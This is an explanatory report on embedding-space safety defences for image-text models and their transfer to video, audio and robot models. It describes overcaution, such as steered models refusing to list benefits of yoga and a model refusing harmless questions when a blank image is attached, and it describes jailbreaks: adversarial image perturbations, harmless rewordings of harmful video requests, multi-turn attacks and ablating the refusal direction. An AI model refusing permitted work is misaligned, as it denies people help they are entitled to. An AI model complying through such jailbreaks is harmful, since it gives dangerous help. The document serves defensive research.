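# Do embedding-space defences for image-text models carry over to video, audio-visual and embodied AI?

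## What is an embedding-space defence, and what would it mean for one to carry over?

An embedding-space defence is a safety method that works on the numbers inside an AI model. For example, a model that answers questions about pictures turns the picture and the question into long lists of numbers (vectors) and uses them to compute its answer. The defence checks these vectors for signs of a harmful request, or changes them so that the model refuses. Filters, the more familiar safeguard, check the model's inputs or outputs from outside.

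Researchers built most of these defences for image-text models, which take a still picture and some text and reply in text. Developers have since released models that take video and speech, reply in speech, or move a robot arm. Like image-text models, many of these have a language model at their core, so a defence that acts on the language model might work in them too. That depends first on the route an input takes.

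### From picture to answer

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a cleaning product and asks what happens if you mix it with bleach. Qwen3-VL is a family of open-weight models (anyone can download the parameters). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the three components that process the photo and the question: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The vision encoder, a neural network, computes a vector for each small patch of the photo. The projector, a two-layer network, merges each two-by-two block of these vectors into one vector of the size the language model works with. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version produces 256 of these merged vectors for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. A vector that an encoder makes from an image, a video frame or a stretch of sound is usually called an embedding.

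The third component is the language model. It receives the embeddings and the vectors for the words of the question as one sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the older Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors enter the context like those of any other token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The language model is a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position using the positions before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the final position to compute probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write the embeddings of a picture x as e = P(E(x)), where E is the encoder and P is the projector. Each layer l then turns the hidden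 states h(l) into h(l+1).

A developer can intervene at three places along this route:

- At the encoder, by fine-tuning it until a manipulated picture gets nearly the same embedding as the clean one (encoder hardening).
- Between projector and language model, by checking or correcting the embeddings themselves.
- Inside the language model, where a small classifier can read the hidden states and flag the input (a hidden-state detector), or where the developer can add a chosen vector to them (steering).

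Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from intermediate layers of its encoder and adds them directly to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. A check on the projector's main output would miss the image information added this way.

Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, distinguish such internal defences from those at the input and the output. An input filter might add noise to the picture to break up an adversarial pattern, or rewrite the question. An output filter has a second model judge the finished answer. An output filter for text has the advantage of working the same way whether the request arrived as text, picture or speech, but it requires running another model. Reading hidden states that the main model has already computed takes far less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a linear classifier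 on every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, several orders of magnitude fewer than a small separate classifier. On a fixed collection of jailbreak attempts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, such classifiers were about as robust as separate fine-tuned ones when every system was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. This is good evidence for one subject area, but little evidence about pictures or sound.

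These defences require access to the model's internals. A company that rents a model through an online interface gets only inputs and outputs, so only the model's developer and people who run open-weight models themselves can use them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for example, concerns this kind of monitor for Google's closed models. With open weights, attackers have the same access. Anyone who can add a vector to the hidden states can also remove one, so these defences let an operator restrain a model's users but do not restrain the operator.

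### The refusal direction

Many of these methods go back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and recorded the hidden states at the tokens that follow the instruction. For each layer and position they averaged the harmful group, averaged the harmless group and subtracted:

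v = (mean hidden state on harmful inputs) − (mean hidden state on harmless inputs)

This gave them one candidate vector per layer and position. They took the one that did best on a further 32 instructions of each kind as the model's refusal direction. Some later papers sort the examples by the model's behaviour as well as by content. For example, *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) keeps only harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered.

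One can do two things with v. The projection of a hidden state onto v measures how far the state lies along the direction, and a detector can use it as a score. Wang and colleagues centre and scale it, with m for the harmless mean:

score(h) = (h − m) · v / |v|²

The average harmless input then scores 0 and the average harmful input scores 1. Steering instead moves the hidden state along v while the model runs:

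h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. When Arditi and colleagues added v to the hidden states on harmless instructions, models that normally answered began to refuse. One of them, asked for three benefits of yoga, declined on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the component along v instead, the models stopped refusing harmful requests.

*Minionese* (2026) summarises later work, which found that many different directions can trigger refusal in the same model, and that a model can encode that a request is harmful separately from whether it will refuse. A jailbreak may suppress the refusal signal but leave the harm signal in place, in which case a detector of the harm signal could still work.

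### A worked example in two dimensions

Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, but this toy model uses two to show the arithmetic. Two harmful requests have hidden states (4, 5) and (6, 3), and two harmless ones have (0, 2) and (2, 0). The harmful mean is (5, 4) and the harmless mean is (1, 1), so their difference is v = (4, 3), and |v|² = 16 + 9 = 25. The model refuses whenever the score exceeds 0.5.

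Now suppose a harmful request comes with a picture attached, and its hidden state is (2, 3). Subtracting the harmless mean leaves (1, 2), whose dot product with v is 4 + 6 = 10. The score is 10/25 = 0.4, and the model answers. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports a similar effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which refused 90.7% of harmful requests given as text alone and 76.9% when a harmful image came with them.

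Steering with α = 0.5 moves the state to (2, 3) + 0.5 × (4, 3) = (4, 4.5). The new score is 0.9 and the model refuses, as intended. But the same steering also applies to all other requests. The results below show its effect on two harmless questions, one about a holiday photo, with hidden state (1, 2), and one about sharpening a kitchen knife, with hidden state (3, 2).

| Input | Score without steering | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 |
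|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with picture | 0.40, answered | 0.60, refused | 0.90, refused |
| Holiday photo | 0.12, answered | 0.32, answered | 0.62, refused |
| Kitchen knife | 0.44, answered | 0.64, refused | 0.94, refused |

A smaller α stops the model from wrongly refusing the holiday photo, but no positive α does the same for the knife question without also letting the harmful request through. Adding αv raises every input's score by α, because αv · v / |v|² = α. The order of the inputs therefore never changes, and steering has the same effect as lowering the threshold for refusal. D'Incà and colleagues first tried a variant that scales the push by the input's own projection. This gives the holiday photo a smaller push than the harmful request, but gives the knife question a larger one. If the direction ranks a harmless input above a harmful one, fixing the error requires a better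 direction, a correction of the hidden states before scoring, or a rule that decides which inputs to steer.

Values of α from different papers are not comparable, because some authors add v unscaled and others first scale it to length one. In the example, v has length 5, so an α of 0.5 in the first convention is equivalent to 2.5 in the second.

### Why harmless inputs belong in every test

Three measures recur in the literature. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test inputs that draw a harmful response, so lower is safer. The refusal rate is the share of inputs that the model declines, and papers have to report it separately for harmful and harmless inputs. The over-refusal rate is the refusal rate on harmless inputs.

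Attack success and refusal rates on harmful inputs need not add up to 100%, because a model can also ramble, or misread the picture and describe something innocent. A defence that scrambles the hidden states badly enough will therefore look very safe if only attack success is measured. Arditi and colleagues avoided this by scoring refusal and harmfulness separately. A simple way to count refusals is to search the response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) points out that the phrase list of one common image benchmark also contains "self-care" and "harm reduction". Some helpful answers are therefore counted as refusals, so the resulting over-refusal rates are upper bounds.

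*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) shows that a 100% refusal rate on harmful prompts is, by itself, little evidence that a defence works. The paper computes eleven refusal directions from different kinds of declined request, such as hate speech, help with crime and questions too vague to answer, and steers three text models of 7 to 9 billion parameters along each. The directions differed a good deal, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation), but steering along them had nearly the same effect. With six of the eleven, Gemma 2 9B refused every prompt in the test, harmful or harmless. Accuracy, the share of prompts handled correctly, stayed at 50%, the same as without steering. These figures come from near-maximal steering strengths, and the test was designed so that the model already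 refused half of the harmless prompts before steering, so they do not rule out a better balance at a lower α.

The baseline needs the same care, because attaching an image can change how often a model refuses even without a defence. Zhang and colleagues used no defence and only attached a blank white picture to text questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12 of 100 harmless but sensitive-sounding questions without the picture and 63 with it. On harmful prompts, the same picture lowered attack success by 5 to 18 points across the models tested, so a test that used only harmful prompts would have made it look like a mild defence. Three open-weight models showed no such increase in refusals of harmless questions, so the baseline has to be measured on the model under test, with the same kind of attachment and the defence switched off.

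### How the other models differ

A video model usually runs a vision encoder over a sample of the frames and then answers in text, like an image-text model. Qwen3-VL puts a written timestamp before each group of frames. Because every frame adds tokens, developers also compress the input. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), for example, describes a model that merges every two frames into one. Both sampling and compression lose information. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) states that "no encoder can recover an event from an unsampled frame". Steering inside the language model cannot react to such a frame either, because the frame was never turned into a vector.

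An audio-language model has a sound encoder instead of the vision encoder, or alongside it. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that produces one embedding for roughly every 80 milliseconds of sound, so ten seconds of speech become about 125 embeddings. The request itself arrives as sound, whereas in most image-text tests at least part of it is typed.

An omni-modal model takes text, images, audio and video as input, and often speaks its answer. Qwen3-Omni uses one network to write text and another to produce speech, and in theory the first sound can follow 234 milliseconds after audio input or 547 milliseconds after video input. An output filter that waits for the complete answer would delay that first sound. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) describes a model that continues to take in sound and images while it speaks. Refusal directions usually come from hidden states at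 the end of the request, but in such a conversation it is not obvious where the request ends.

The largest change comes with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), some of them write movements as tokens that the language model predicts, while others attach a separate network that reads the language model's hidden states and outputs real-valued commands. Both kinds commonly predict several movements at once. *ScaleVLA* (2026), for example, predicts 16 steps on one benchmark and carries out eight before it plans again, so a detector that reads the hidden states once per prediction runs only once for every eight commands. Refusals also can't be counted by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", because the output is movement, and a robot that stops may have refused, failed or finished.

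### Three senses of carrying over

A claim that steering "works on video" can mean that the vector, the procedure, or only the idea carried over.

In the strictest sense, carrying a defence over means computing the vector v from text and adding it unchanged when the input is a picture or a clip. This is possible only inside the language model that produced v, or a very closely related one, because the coordinates of one model's hidden states have no meaning in another's. It also takes the least work, since nobody has to collect harmful videos. D'Incà and colleagues tried it on still images in three models and found that, at most layers, steering along the text direction led the models to refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, though, it also made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe ones, so the vector carried over but was unusable at that layer without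 a correction.

Even when the vector does not carry over, a developer can repeat the procedure by collecting harmful and harmless examples in the new channel, or for the new model, and recomputing the difference of means. Wang and colleagues did this in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and found that the new directions had cosine similarities to the text direction of 0.94 for images, 0.97 for audio and 0.90 for video. These similarities suggest that the text vector might have worked nearly as well. But the images and videos were slides of black text on white, and the audio was the same sentences read by a speech synthesiser. Footage of an actual event is a harder case, and the similarity may well be lower.

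Sometimes only the general idea carries over, that a model's internal vectors contain information that is useful to read or change. For example, if a robot model never refuses in words, the developer can't compare its average vectors for refused and answered requests. The developer has to choose a different contrast, such as successful and failed runs, and needs new data and a new measure of success.

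The same distinction applies to the other defences. One can plug a hardened encoder into a new model unchanged, repeat the hardening on the new model's own encoder, or keep only the aim of stable embeddings. One can likewise keep a detector's trained weights, repeat its training on new examples, or start from a different target.

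## How do these defences work on models that take still images and text?

Encoder hardening is designed to counter pictures that an attacker has secretly altered. Hidden-state detectors and steering are designed mostly to counter harmful requests that a model would refuse as plain text but answers when they come with a picture.

### Encoder hardening

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) showed in *Robust CLIP* that an attacker can completely change a model's caption by altering the photo only slightly. They tested LLaVA-1.5, an image-text model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters, which gave a correct caption for a photo of a train. They then changed the photo's colour values by at most 4 each on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a limit that papers write as ε = 4/255, and the model's caption became advice to sell one's stocks. The attack works because LLaVA's vision encoder, a widely used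 network called CLIP, computes a very different embedding for the altered photo, and the language model receives the photo only as an embedding.

Their defence is a form of encoder hardening called FARE. Write φ₀ for the original encoder, φ for the new one, x for the clean picture and z for an altered version. The loss for one picture is

L(x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all z within ε of x

Each training step searches for the altered picture z whose new embedding is farthest from the original embedding of x, then adjusts φ to bring the two embeddings closer. Because the clean picture is one of the permitted z, a low loss also keeps the embeddings of clean pictures near their old values. This is convenient because LLaVA's projector and language model, which were trained on the old embeddings, can keep their weights. Training needs no labels or harmful examples, and it took about 0.2% of the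 computation used to train CLIP.

Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six chosen sentences, testing each sentence on 25 pictures. At ε = 4/255, all 150 attacks succeeded against the original encoder and none succeeded against a FARE encoder trained at the same ε. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps. Attacks of only 500 steps succeeded much less often, so a weaker test could have overstated how well a defence works.

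Hardening the model lowered its quality on clean pictures. LLaVA's average score over two captioning and two question-answering benchmarks fell from 76.2 to 65.0. It is also easier to stop an attacker from forcing a particular sentence than to keep the model's answers correct. When the attacker only wanted to spoil the answers, the hardened model's average dropped to 26.3, compared with 1.0 for the original model. Attacks that spoil answers may matter more for a robot, because it has to see its surroundings correctly.

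FARE prevented most of the extra harmful compliance caused by manipulated pictures, but it did not make LLaVA comply with fewer harmful requests when the picture was unaltered. Schlarmann and colleagues also optimised pictures to make LLaVA comply with harmful prompts, and tested them with 40 prompts. At ε = 32/255, LLaVA complied with 28 prompts when it used the original encoder and 16 when it used the hardened one. With an unaltered picture, it complied with 12 and 13 respectively. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

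Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, tried to reduce the damage to clean pictures. They found that accuracy on clean pictures drops sharply early in FARE training, and drops further for larger ε. FARE's formula limits the drift of clean embeddings only indirectly, so LORE adds an explicit limit. It minimises the same loss, subject to

‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ‖φ₀(x)‖²

where ρ sets how much drift to allow. With ρ = 0.1, the value in many of their experiments, the new embedding of a clean picture may differ from the old one by up to √0.1, or about 32%, of the old one's length. Training cannot enforce this exactly for every picture. LORE instead charges a penalty for exceeding the limit, and a small second network sets the size of the penalty for each picture. The algorithm updates the encoder five times and then the penalty network once, which raises the penalty where embeddings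 have drifted too far. A single penalty for all pictures would limit only the average drift, and in a comparison it gave lower accuracy on attacked pictures.

Khodabandeh and colleagues measured a CLIP encoder's accuracy on 13 image-classification datasets that were not used in the fine-tuning. Both hardened versions below were trained at ε = 4/255.

| Encoder | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack at ε = 4/255 |
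|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 44.7% | 18.2% |
| LORE | 50.2% | 22.5% |

LORE does better in both columns, but it still loses about 14 points of accuracy on clean pictures and classifies fewer than a quarter of attacked pictures correctly. The procedure also worked on DINOv2, an encoder that learns from pictures without text, although each encoder needs its own training. After training at ε = 8/255, the larger of two DINOv2 encoders classified 80.5% of clean pictures correctly with LORE and 69.4% with FARE.

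A hardened encoder is the same size as the original, so neither method slows the model down in use. Which method trains faster depends on the encoder. One CLIP encoder needed 23 minutes with LORE and 64 with FARE to reach 30% accuracy under a milder attack, but another needed 60 minutes with LORE and 34 with FARE. Khodabandeh and colleagues tested the encoder only on its own, mostly by classifying pictures, so it is unknown whether LORE's advantage would also show up in the answers of a language model attached to it.

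### Hidden-state detectors

A detector leaves the model unchanged and only decides whether a request should go ahead. It is hard for a detector to tell an attack from an unfamiliar kind of harmless input. Hua, Li and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*. They tested JailDAM, an earlier detector that learns only from harmless inputs and flags whatever looks different. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). JailDAM reached 0.91 in its original setting. When they added harmless inputs of kinds it had not seen, such as questions about medical images, its AUROC fell to 0.71, and the share of flagged inputs that were harmful fell from 95% to 57%.

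Their own method, representational contrastive scoring, therefore models both harmless and harmful inputs. It has three stages.

The first stage chooses a layer. Hua and colleagues used pairs of prompts with almost the same wording, one harmless and one harmful. With unpaired prompts, a layer could appear to separate harm when it only separates topics. For each layer, they took the hidden state at the last token of the input and computed three quantities: how wide a gap a linear classifier can find between the two groups, how tightly each group clusters, and how far apart the groups are relative to their spread. The last of these is

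R = ‖μ(harmless) − μ(harmful)‖ / ½(σ(harmless) + σ(harmful))

where μ is a group's mean and σ the average distance of its members from that mean. The combined score favoured middle layers, 14 to 16 in a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 and 20 to 22 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their explanation is that early layers hold low-level features, while the final ones are too specialised for the model's original training task.

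In the second stage, a small network compresses the hidden state, which may have 4,096 coordinates, to 256. Training pulls examples from the same dataset together, pushes different datasets apart, and separates the centre of all harmless examples from the centre of all harmful ones.

The third stage computes the score. The method does not treat harmless inputs as one large cloud. It fits a separate Gaussian, with its own mean μ and covariance Σ, to each harmless dataset, and does the same for each harmful one. The distance of a compressed state z from a dataset is

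D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the dataset varies little. The score is the distance to the nearest harmless dataset minus the distance to the nearest harmful one, so a high score means the input lies closer to known attacks. Hua and colleagues also built a variant without Gaussians, which compares the input's distance to the 50th-nearest harmless example with its distance to the 50th-nearest harmful one.

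Suppose a user asks about an X-ray and the training data contained nothing similar. The hidden state might lie at distance 6 from the nearest harmless dataset and 9 from the nearest harmful one. A detector fitted only to harmless data that flags everything beyond distance 4 would reject the question. A contrastive detector subtracts the harmful distance from the harmless one, which gives 6 − 9 = −3, so with a threshold of zero it would accept the question.

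Hua and colleagues trained the detector on about 2,000 examples and, for one of the attack collections, tested it on a type of attack left out of training. On LLaVA, the Gaussian version reached an AUROC of 0.986 and caught 97.2% of harmful inputs, but flagged 15.2% of harmless ones. The nearest-neighbour version caught 94.1% of harmful inputs and flagged 10.1% of harmless ones. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two versions flagged between 18% and 25% of harmless inputs.

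These false alarms matter more in use than in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. At its rates on LLaVA, the Gaussian version would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 150 of the 990 harmless requests, so only about 6% of its alarms would be correct. Hua and colleagues point out that a developer can choose a stricter threshold, such as one that flags fewer than 1% of harmless inputs, but their main results do not show how many attacks would then get through.

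The detector adds 4% to 5.5% to the time the model needs to process the input, and it can stop a request before the model generates any text. However, it needs the model's own hidden states. Hua and colleagues also tried embeddings from FLAVA, a separate general-purpose image-text model. A detector based on these embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.977 in an easy test with a single harmless dataset, but on the harder mix of datasets the best simple classifier reached only 0.617. A high score in the easy test is therefore weak evidence that a detector has found harm, because it may only have learned to recognise one dataset.

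### Removing the shift that a picture causes

Steering can change a model's response to a request that a detector could only block. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) examine why a picture makes a model answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. They argue that the model still recognises the harm but fails to refuse. In three image-text models of 7 to 19 billion parameters, the hidden states formed three separate groups: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. If the model had mistaken the answered requests for harmless ones, their hidden states should have resembled those of harmless requests. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about risk or illegality.

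The refusal direction compares harmful with harmless inputs. Wei and colleagues instead compare two groups of harmful inputs, those that the model answered and those that it refused:

d = (μ(answered) − μ(refused)) / ‖μ(answered) − μ(refused)‖

They then run each new request twice, once with its picture and once without. The difference Δh between the two hidden states is the shift that the picture caused. Part of this shift is ordinary visual content that the model needs for its answer. The part along d is

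s = Δh · d

If s/‖Δh‖ is above 0.2, the method subtracts s·d from the hidden state at the last token, just before the model produces its first word. Otherwise it changes nothing. The threshold is 0.2 because harmful requests that get through tend to have values above 0.3 and harmless ones below 0.1.

The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows how this differs from adding the same vector to every input. In that example, the harmful request with a picture had the hidden state (2, 3) and a refusal score of 0.4, so the model answered it. Suppose that without the picture the state is (5, 4), with a score of 1.0, and that d is (−0.8, −0.6), exactly opposite to the refusal direction. The picture has moved the state by (−3, −1), so s = 2.4 + 0.6 = 3, and s/‖Δh‖ = 3/√10 ≈ 0.95, which is above the threshold. Subtracting s·d gives (4.4, 4.8), which brings the score back to 1.0, and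 the model refuses.

The harmless question about sharpening a kitchen knife had the state (3, 2) and a score of 0.44. No fixed steering strength could stop the harmful request without also stopping this one. Suppose the question comes with a photo of the knife, and that without the photo the state is (2.4, 2.8). The photo moved the state by (0.6, −0.8), so s = −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The method therefore does not change the state, and the model answers. The method can treat the two requests differently because it compares each one with its own text-only version.

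Wei and colleagues computed d from 50 answered and 50 refused requests in HADES, a benchmark that pairs harmful prompts with pictures. On the HADES pictures that combine a generated scene with printed harmful keywords, the method cut LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate from 84.9% to 12.4%. Two earlier methods that correct hidden states left it at 72.9% and 74.5%. The method reduced LLaVA's score on MM-Vet, a benchmark of general visual skills, from 32.1 to 31.6 and left its scores on two other benchmarks unchanged. One of the earlier methods cut the MM-Vet score to 15.3. All three benchmarks consist of ordinary questions, so these scores are weak evidence of how the method affects harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as the one about the knife.

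The defence requires two additional passes over the input. Wei and colleagues consider this extra computation negligible compared with generating a long answer, but it would be a larger share of the total for a model that gives short answers or takes long inputs.

Relying on a text-only version may also be a weakness. If the user types "How do I do this?" and only the picture shows what "this" is, the text alone is harmless and the model has no reason to refuse. On HADES prompts of this kind, the method reduced the attack success rate on LLaVA only from 67.0% to 35.3%. The rate fell much further on the other two models, from 66.8% to 9.2% and from 67.7% to 3.6%, so the weakness does not appear in every model. The method cannot stop harmful requests made entirely in text, because there is no picture whose effect it could remove.

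### Setting the direction and strength for each input

Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSteer*, compute a new steering vector for every request. They run the request as it is, then run it again with a safety sentence that begins "As an AI assistant", and subtract the hidden states a at one layer:

v(raw) = a(picture, text + safety sentence) − a(picture, text)

This vector contains the effect of the safety sentence, but also changes that have nothing to do with safety. To separate the two, Zeng and colleagues collect raw vectors from many harmful and harmless requests in advance and apply singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They keep the top few directions, five in the best setting, and call the space that these span the safety subspace. With these directions as the columns of a matrix B, the part of a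 new vector that lies in the subspace is

v(safe) = BBᵀ v(raw)

The final vector v amplifies this part and shrinks the rest. The decomposition finds the largest common changes, whether or not they concern safety, so the mathematics does not guarantee what the name implies.

A small classifier then reads the hidden states of the last few layers and estimates the probability p that the request is harmful. This sets the strength:

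α = α₀(2p − 1)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

For LLaVA-1.5, the best value of α₀ was 1. A request with p = 0.95 then gets α = 0.9, so the method adds a vector 90% as long as the hidden state. At p = 0.5 the method adds nothing. At p = 0.05 it adds a vector of the same length in the opposite direction, which Zeng and colleagues intend to make harmless answers more informative. So if the classifier mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, the method steers the model away from the safe response. The steering lasts for the first 30 tokens of the answer, and when p is above 0.5 the method also puts a safety sentence in front of the response.

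Zeng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on 40 questions about illegal activity, each in eight versions, one with a blank picture and seven with different attacks. They then added the parts of the method one at a time. A higher MM-Vet score means more useful answers to ordinary questions.

| Configuration | Attack success rate | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 62.8% | 28.1 |
| Safety sentence on every request | 21.2% | 9.2 |
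| Safety sentence only where the classifier expects harm | 21.2% | 27.8 |
| Also steering with the raw vector | 13.4% | 28.0 |
| Also using the safety subspace | 10.9% | 29.7 |
| Also adjusting the strength to p | 5.9% | 29.8 |

In SafeSteer, the safety sentence, a plain-language instruction, alone accounts for about 42 of the 57 points by which attack success fell, and steering accounts for the other 15. The classifier keeps the sentence from ruining harmless answers. A developer who wants to use SafeSteer on another kind of input would therefore have to check that the sentence and the classifier still work there, as well as the steering vector.

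The classifier had an AUROC above 0.99, but the harmless inputs in that test all came from MM-Vet. Hua and colleagues' results with FLAVA show how much a test with a single harmless dataset can overstate performance. Newer models also had less to gain from the defence. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average attack success rate fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, and a single attack that always worked on the undefended model accounted for about half of the 24.4%. With the defence, LLaVA's average response time rose from 1.71 to 2.05 seconds for harmless requests and fell from 4.26 to 2.42 seconds for harmful ones, presumably because refusals are short.

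An attacker who knows how a steering defence works can adapt to it, so tests against a fixed set of attacks give only an upper estimate of its protection. Wei and colleagues tried an attack designed to get around their own method and report that the attack's success rate stayed low.

### What the defences take for granted

Five assumptions follow from how these methods work, though none of the papers sets out a common list. Not every family of methods depends on all five. Most are reasonable for a typed request with a still picture, and a developer can test each one before using a defence on a new kind of model.

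1. The harmful evidence reaches the vectors. The test is to take pairs of inputs that differ only in the harmful part and check whether their vectors differ in a consistent way. Wei and colleagues did something similar when they covered harmful pictures with varying amounts of noise. The less noise there was, the larger the shift along d became. Encoder hardening cannot supply missing evidence, because it aims to reproduce the original embedding, including whatever the original encoder missed.

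2. Harmful and harmless inputs separate in those vectors. Detectors depend on this, and so does any steering method that first decides which inputs to steer. A fair test fixes the share of harmful inputs to catch and then counts false alarms on harmless inputs from sources that played no part in training. Some of these should closely resemble harmful ones. The 10% to 25% of false alarms in Hua and colleagues' results show that the assumption holds only partly even for still pictures. Encoder hardening does not need it, since it treats all pictures alike.

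3. The direction means the same for every kind of input. To test this, a developer can compute a direction from one kind of input, apply it to another, and measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately. A high cosine similarity between the two directions is encouraging but does not replace the measurement. Wei and colleagues computed nine directions from three datasets and three types of picture, and every pair had a similarity above 0.7. But all nine came from typed requests with still pictures, so they say nothing about speech or moving images.

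4. The safe response is a refusal in words. Wei and colleagues obtain their direction by comparing refused with answered requests, and Zeng and colleagues obtain theirs from a safety sentence. Both need a model that already refuses some requests, which a developer can check with the defence switched off. A detector needs only a weaker version of the assumption, that stopping is safe. Encoder hardening avoids it altogether, because the outcome it aims for is the answer that the clean picture would have received.

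5. One decision per input is enough. The detector reads a single hidden state before the answer begins, the shift removal acts once before the first word, and SafeSteer stops after 30 tokens. One can test this by presenting the same harmful content all at once, late in the input, or in several pieces. Hua and colleagues tried conversations in which each message looks harmless but the requests gradually become harmful. Their detectors missed these attacks until the training data included examples of them, although 5 to 10 examples were enough for a large improvement.

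## Why do video models answer requests about harmful footage that they recognise?

A video model can often describe a harmful clip correctly and still help with what it shows, as long as the question sounds innocent. This has two possible causes, which need different defences. The model may miss the harm, in which case its hidden states may contain too little evidence for a defence to use. Or it may recognise the harm but not refuse, and a defence could then try to turn the evidence in its hidden states into a refusal. For clips whose main subject is harmful, the experiments suggest the second cause, although some of the measurements are weaker than they first appear.

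### One video, two wordings

*Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,132 synthetic videos of ten seconds each. To make each video, an image generator drew the main subject of a harmful request, a vision-language model proposed a movement, and a video generator animated the picture. People checked the result of each stage. Each video comes with two versions of the request, which gives 2,264 video-text pairs in 48 categories of harm. The harmful version states the harm outright, while the harmless version replaces the harmful phrase with a reference to the footage, such as "the device shown in the video", so that the text is harmless on its own. Both versions ask for the same thing when read with the video, so a model should refuse both.

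A 72-billion-parameter language model rated each response for harm from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, and counted any response with an average above 2.85 as a successful attack. With this threshold, the model's classifications matched human labels 91% of the time.

They tested 24 models released between July 2024 and March 2025. Attack success averaged 39.1% with the harmful wording and 67.2% with the harmless wording, and it was higher with the harmless wording for every model. It rose from 35.2% to 68.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 7.9% to 23.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the safest models in the test. Larger models were not safer. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL reached 74.0% with the harmless wording.

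The overall rates include some answers that many people would not consider dangerous. For example, attack success was high with either wording (73.7% and 80.2%) in the category for legal, medical and financial advice without expert review. The wording matters most for requests that models have learned to refuse, such as those about violent crimes, where attack success was 17.4% with the harmful wording and 46.7% with the harmless one.

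Liu and colleagues also varied the number of frames that four large models received, from 1 to 64. With the harmless wording, attack success on Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 66.9% with a single frame to 77.2% with more. With the harmful wording, attack success on LLaVA-Video-72B rose from 52.0% to 72.0%. More frames weaken these two models' safety, but most of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's problem is already present with a single still image. This is a reason to expect that some image-text defences will be useful for video.

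It is less clear why additional frames make things worse. With the harmless wording, they may help the model work out what the user wants. That can't be the main reason for LLaVA-Video-72B's increase, because the harmful wording already states the request. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*, attribute the effect to the variety of scenes in a video more than to its length or number of frames.

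### What changes when the words change

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *V-DEAL*, looked for the cause in six open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They combined Video-SafetyBench with parts of two other benchmarks, for a total of 5,020 samples, and gave the models eight frames per video. Each model received both wordings of every question, with the video and without it. A judge model then labelled each response as harmful, as a refusal, or as a safe answer that was not a refusal. These are the averages over the six models:

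| Input | Harmful answers | Refusals | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful wording, no video | 14.20% | 77.05% | 8.76% |
| Harmless wording, no video | 12.40% | 41.47% | 46.15% |
| Harmful wording, harmful video | 35.84% | 53.05% | 11.13% |
| Harmless wording, harmful video | 48.33% | 14.22% | 37.44% |

With the same footage, replacing harmful words in the request with harmless ones cut refusals by about 39 percentage points. Harmful answers rose by only 12 points, while safe answers rose by 26.

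The video also made the models less likely to refuse openly harmful wording. When Zhang and colleagues added it, refusals fell from 77% to 53%, and harmful answers increased in five of the six models. Their experiment did not include harmless footage, so it can't show whether the harm in the video caused this or any video would have had the same effect. The second explanation is a real possibility, since even a blank white picture changed how often some image-text models refused.

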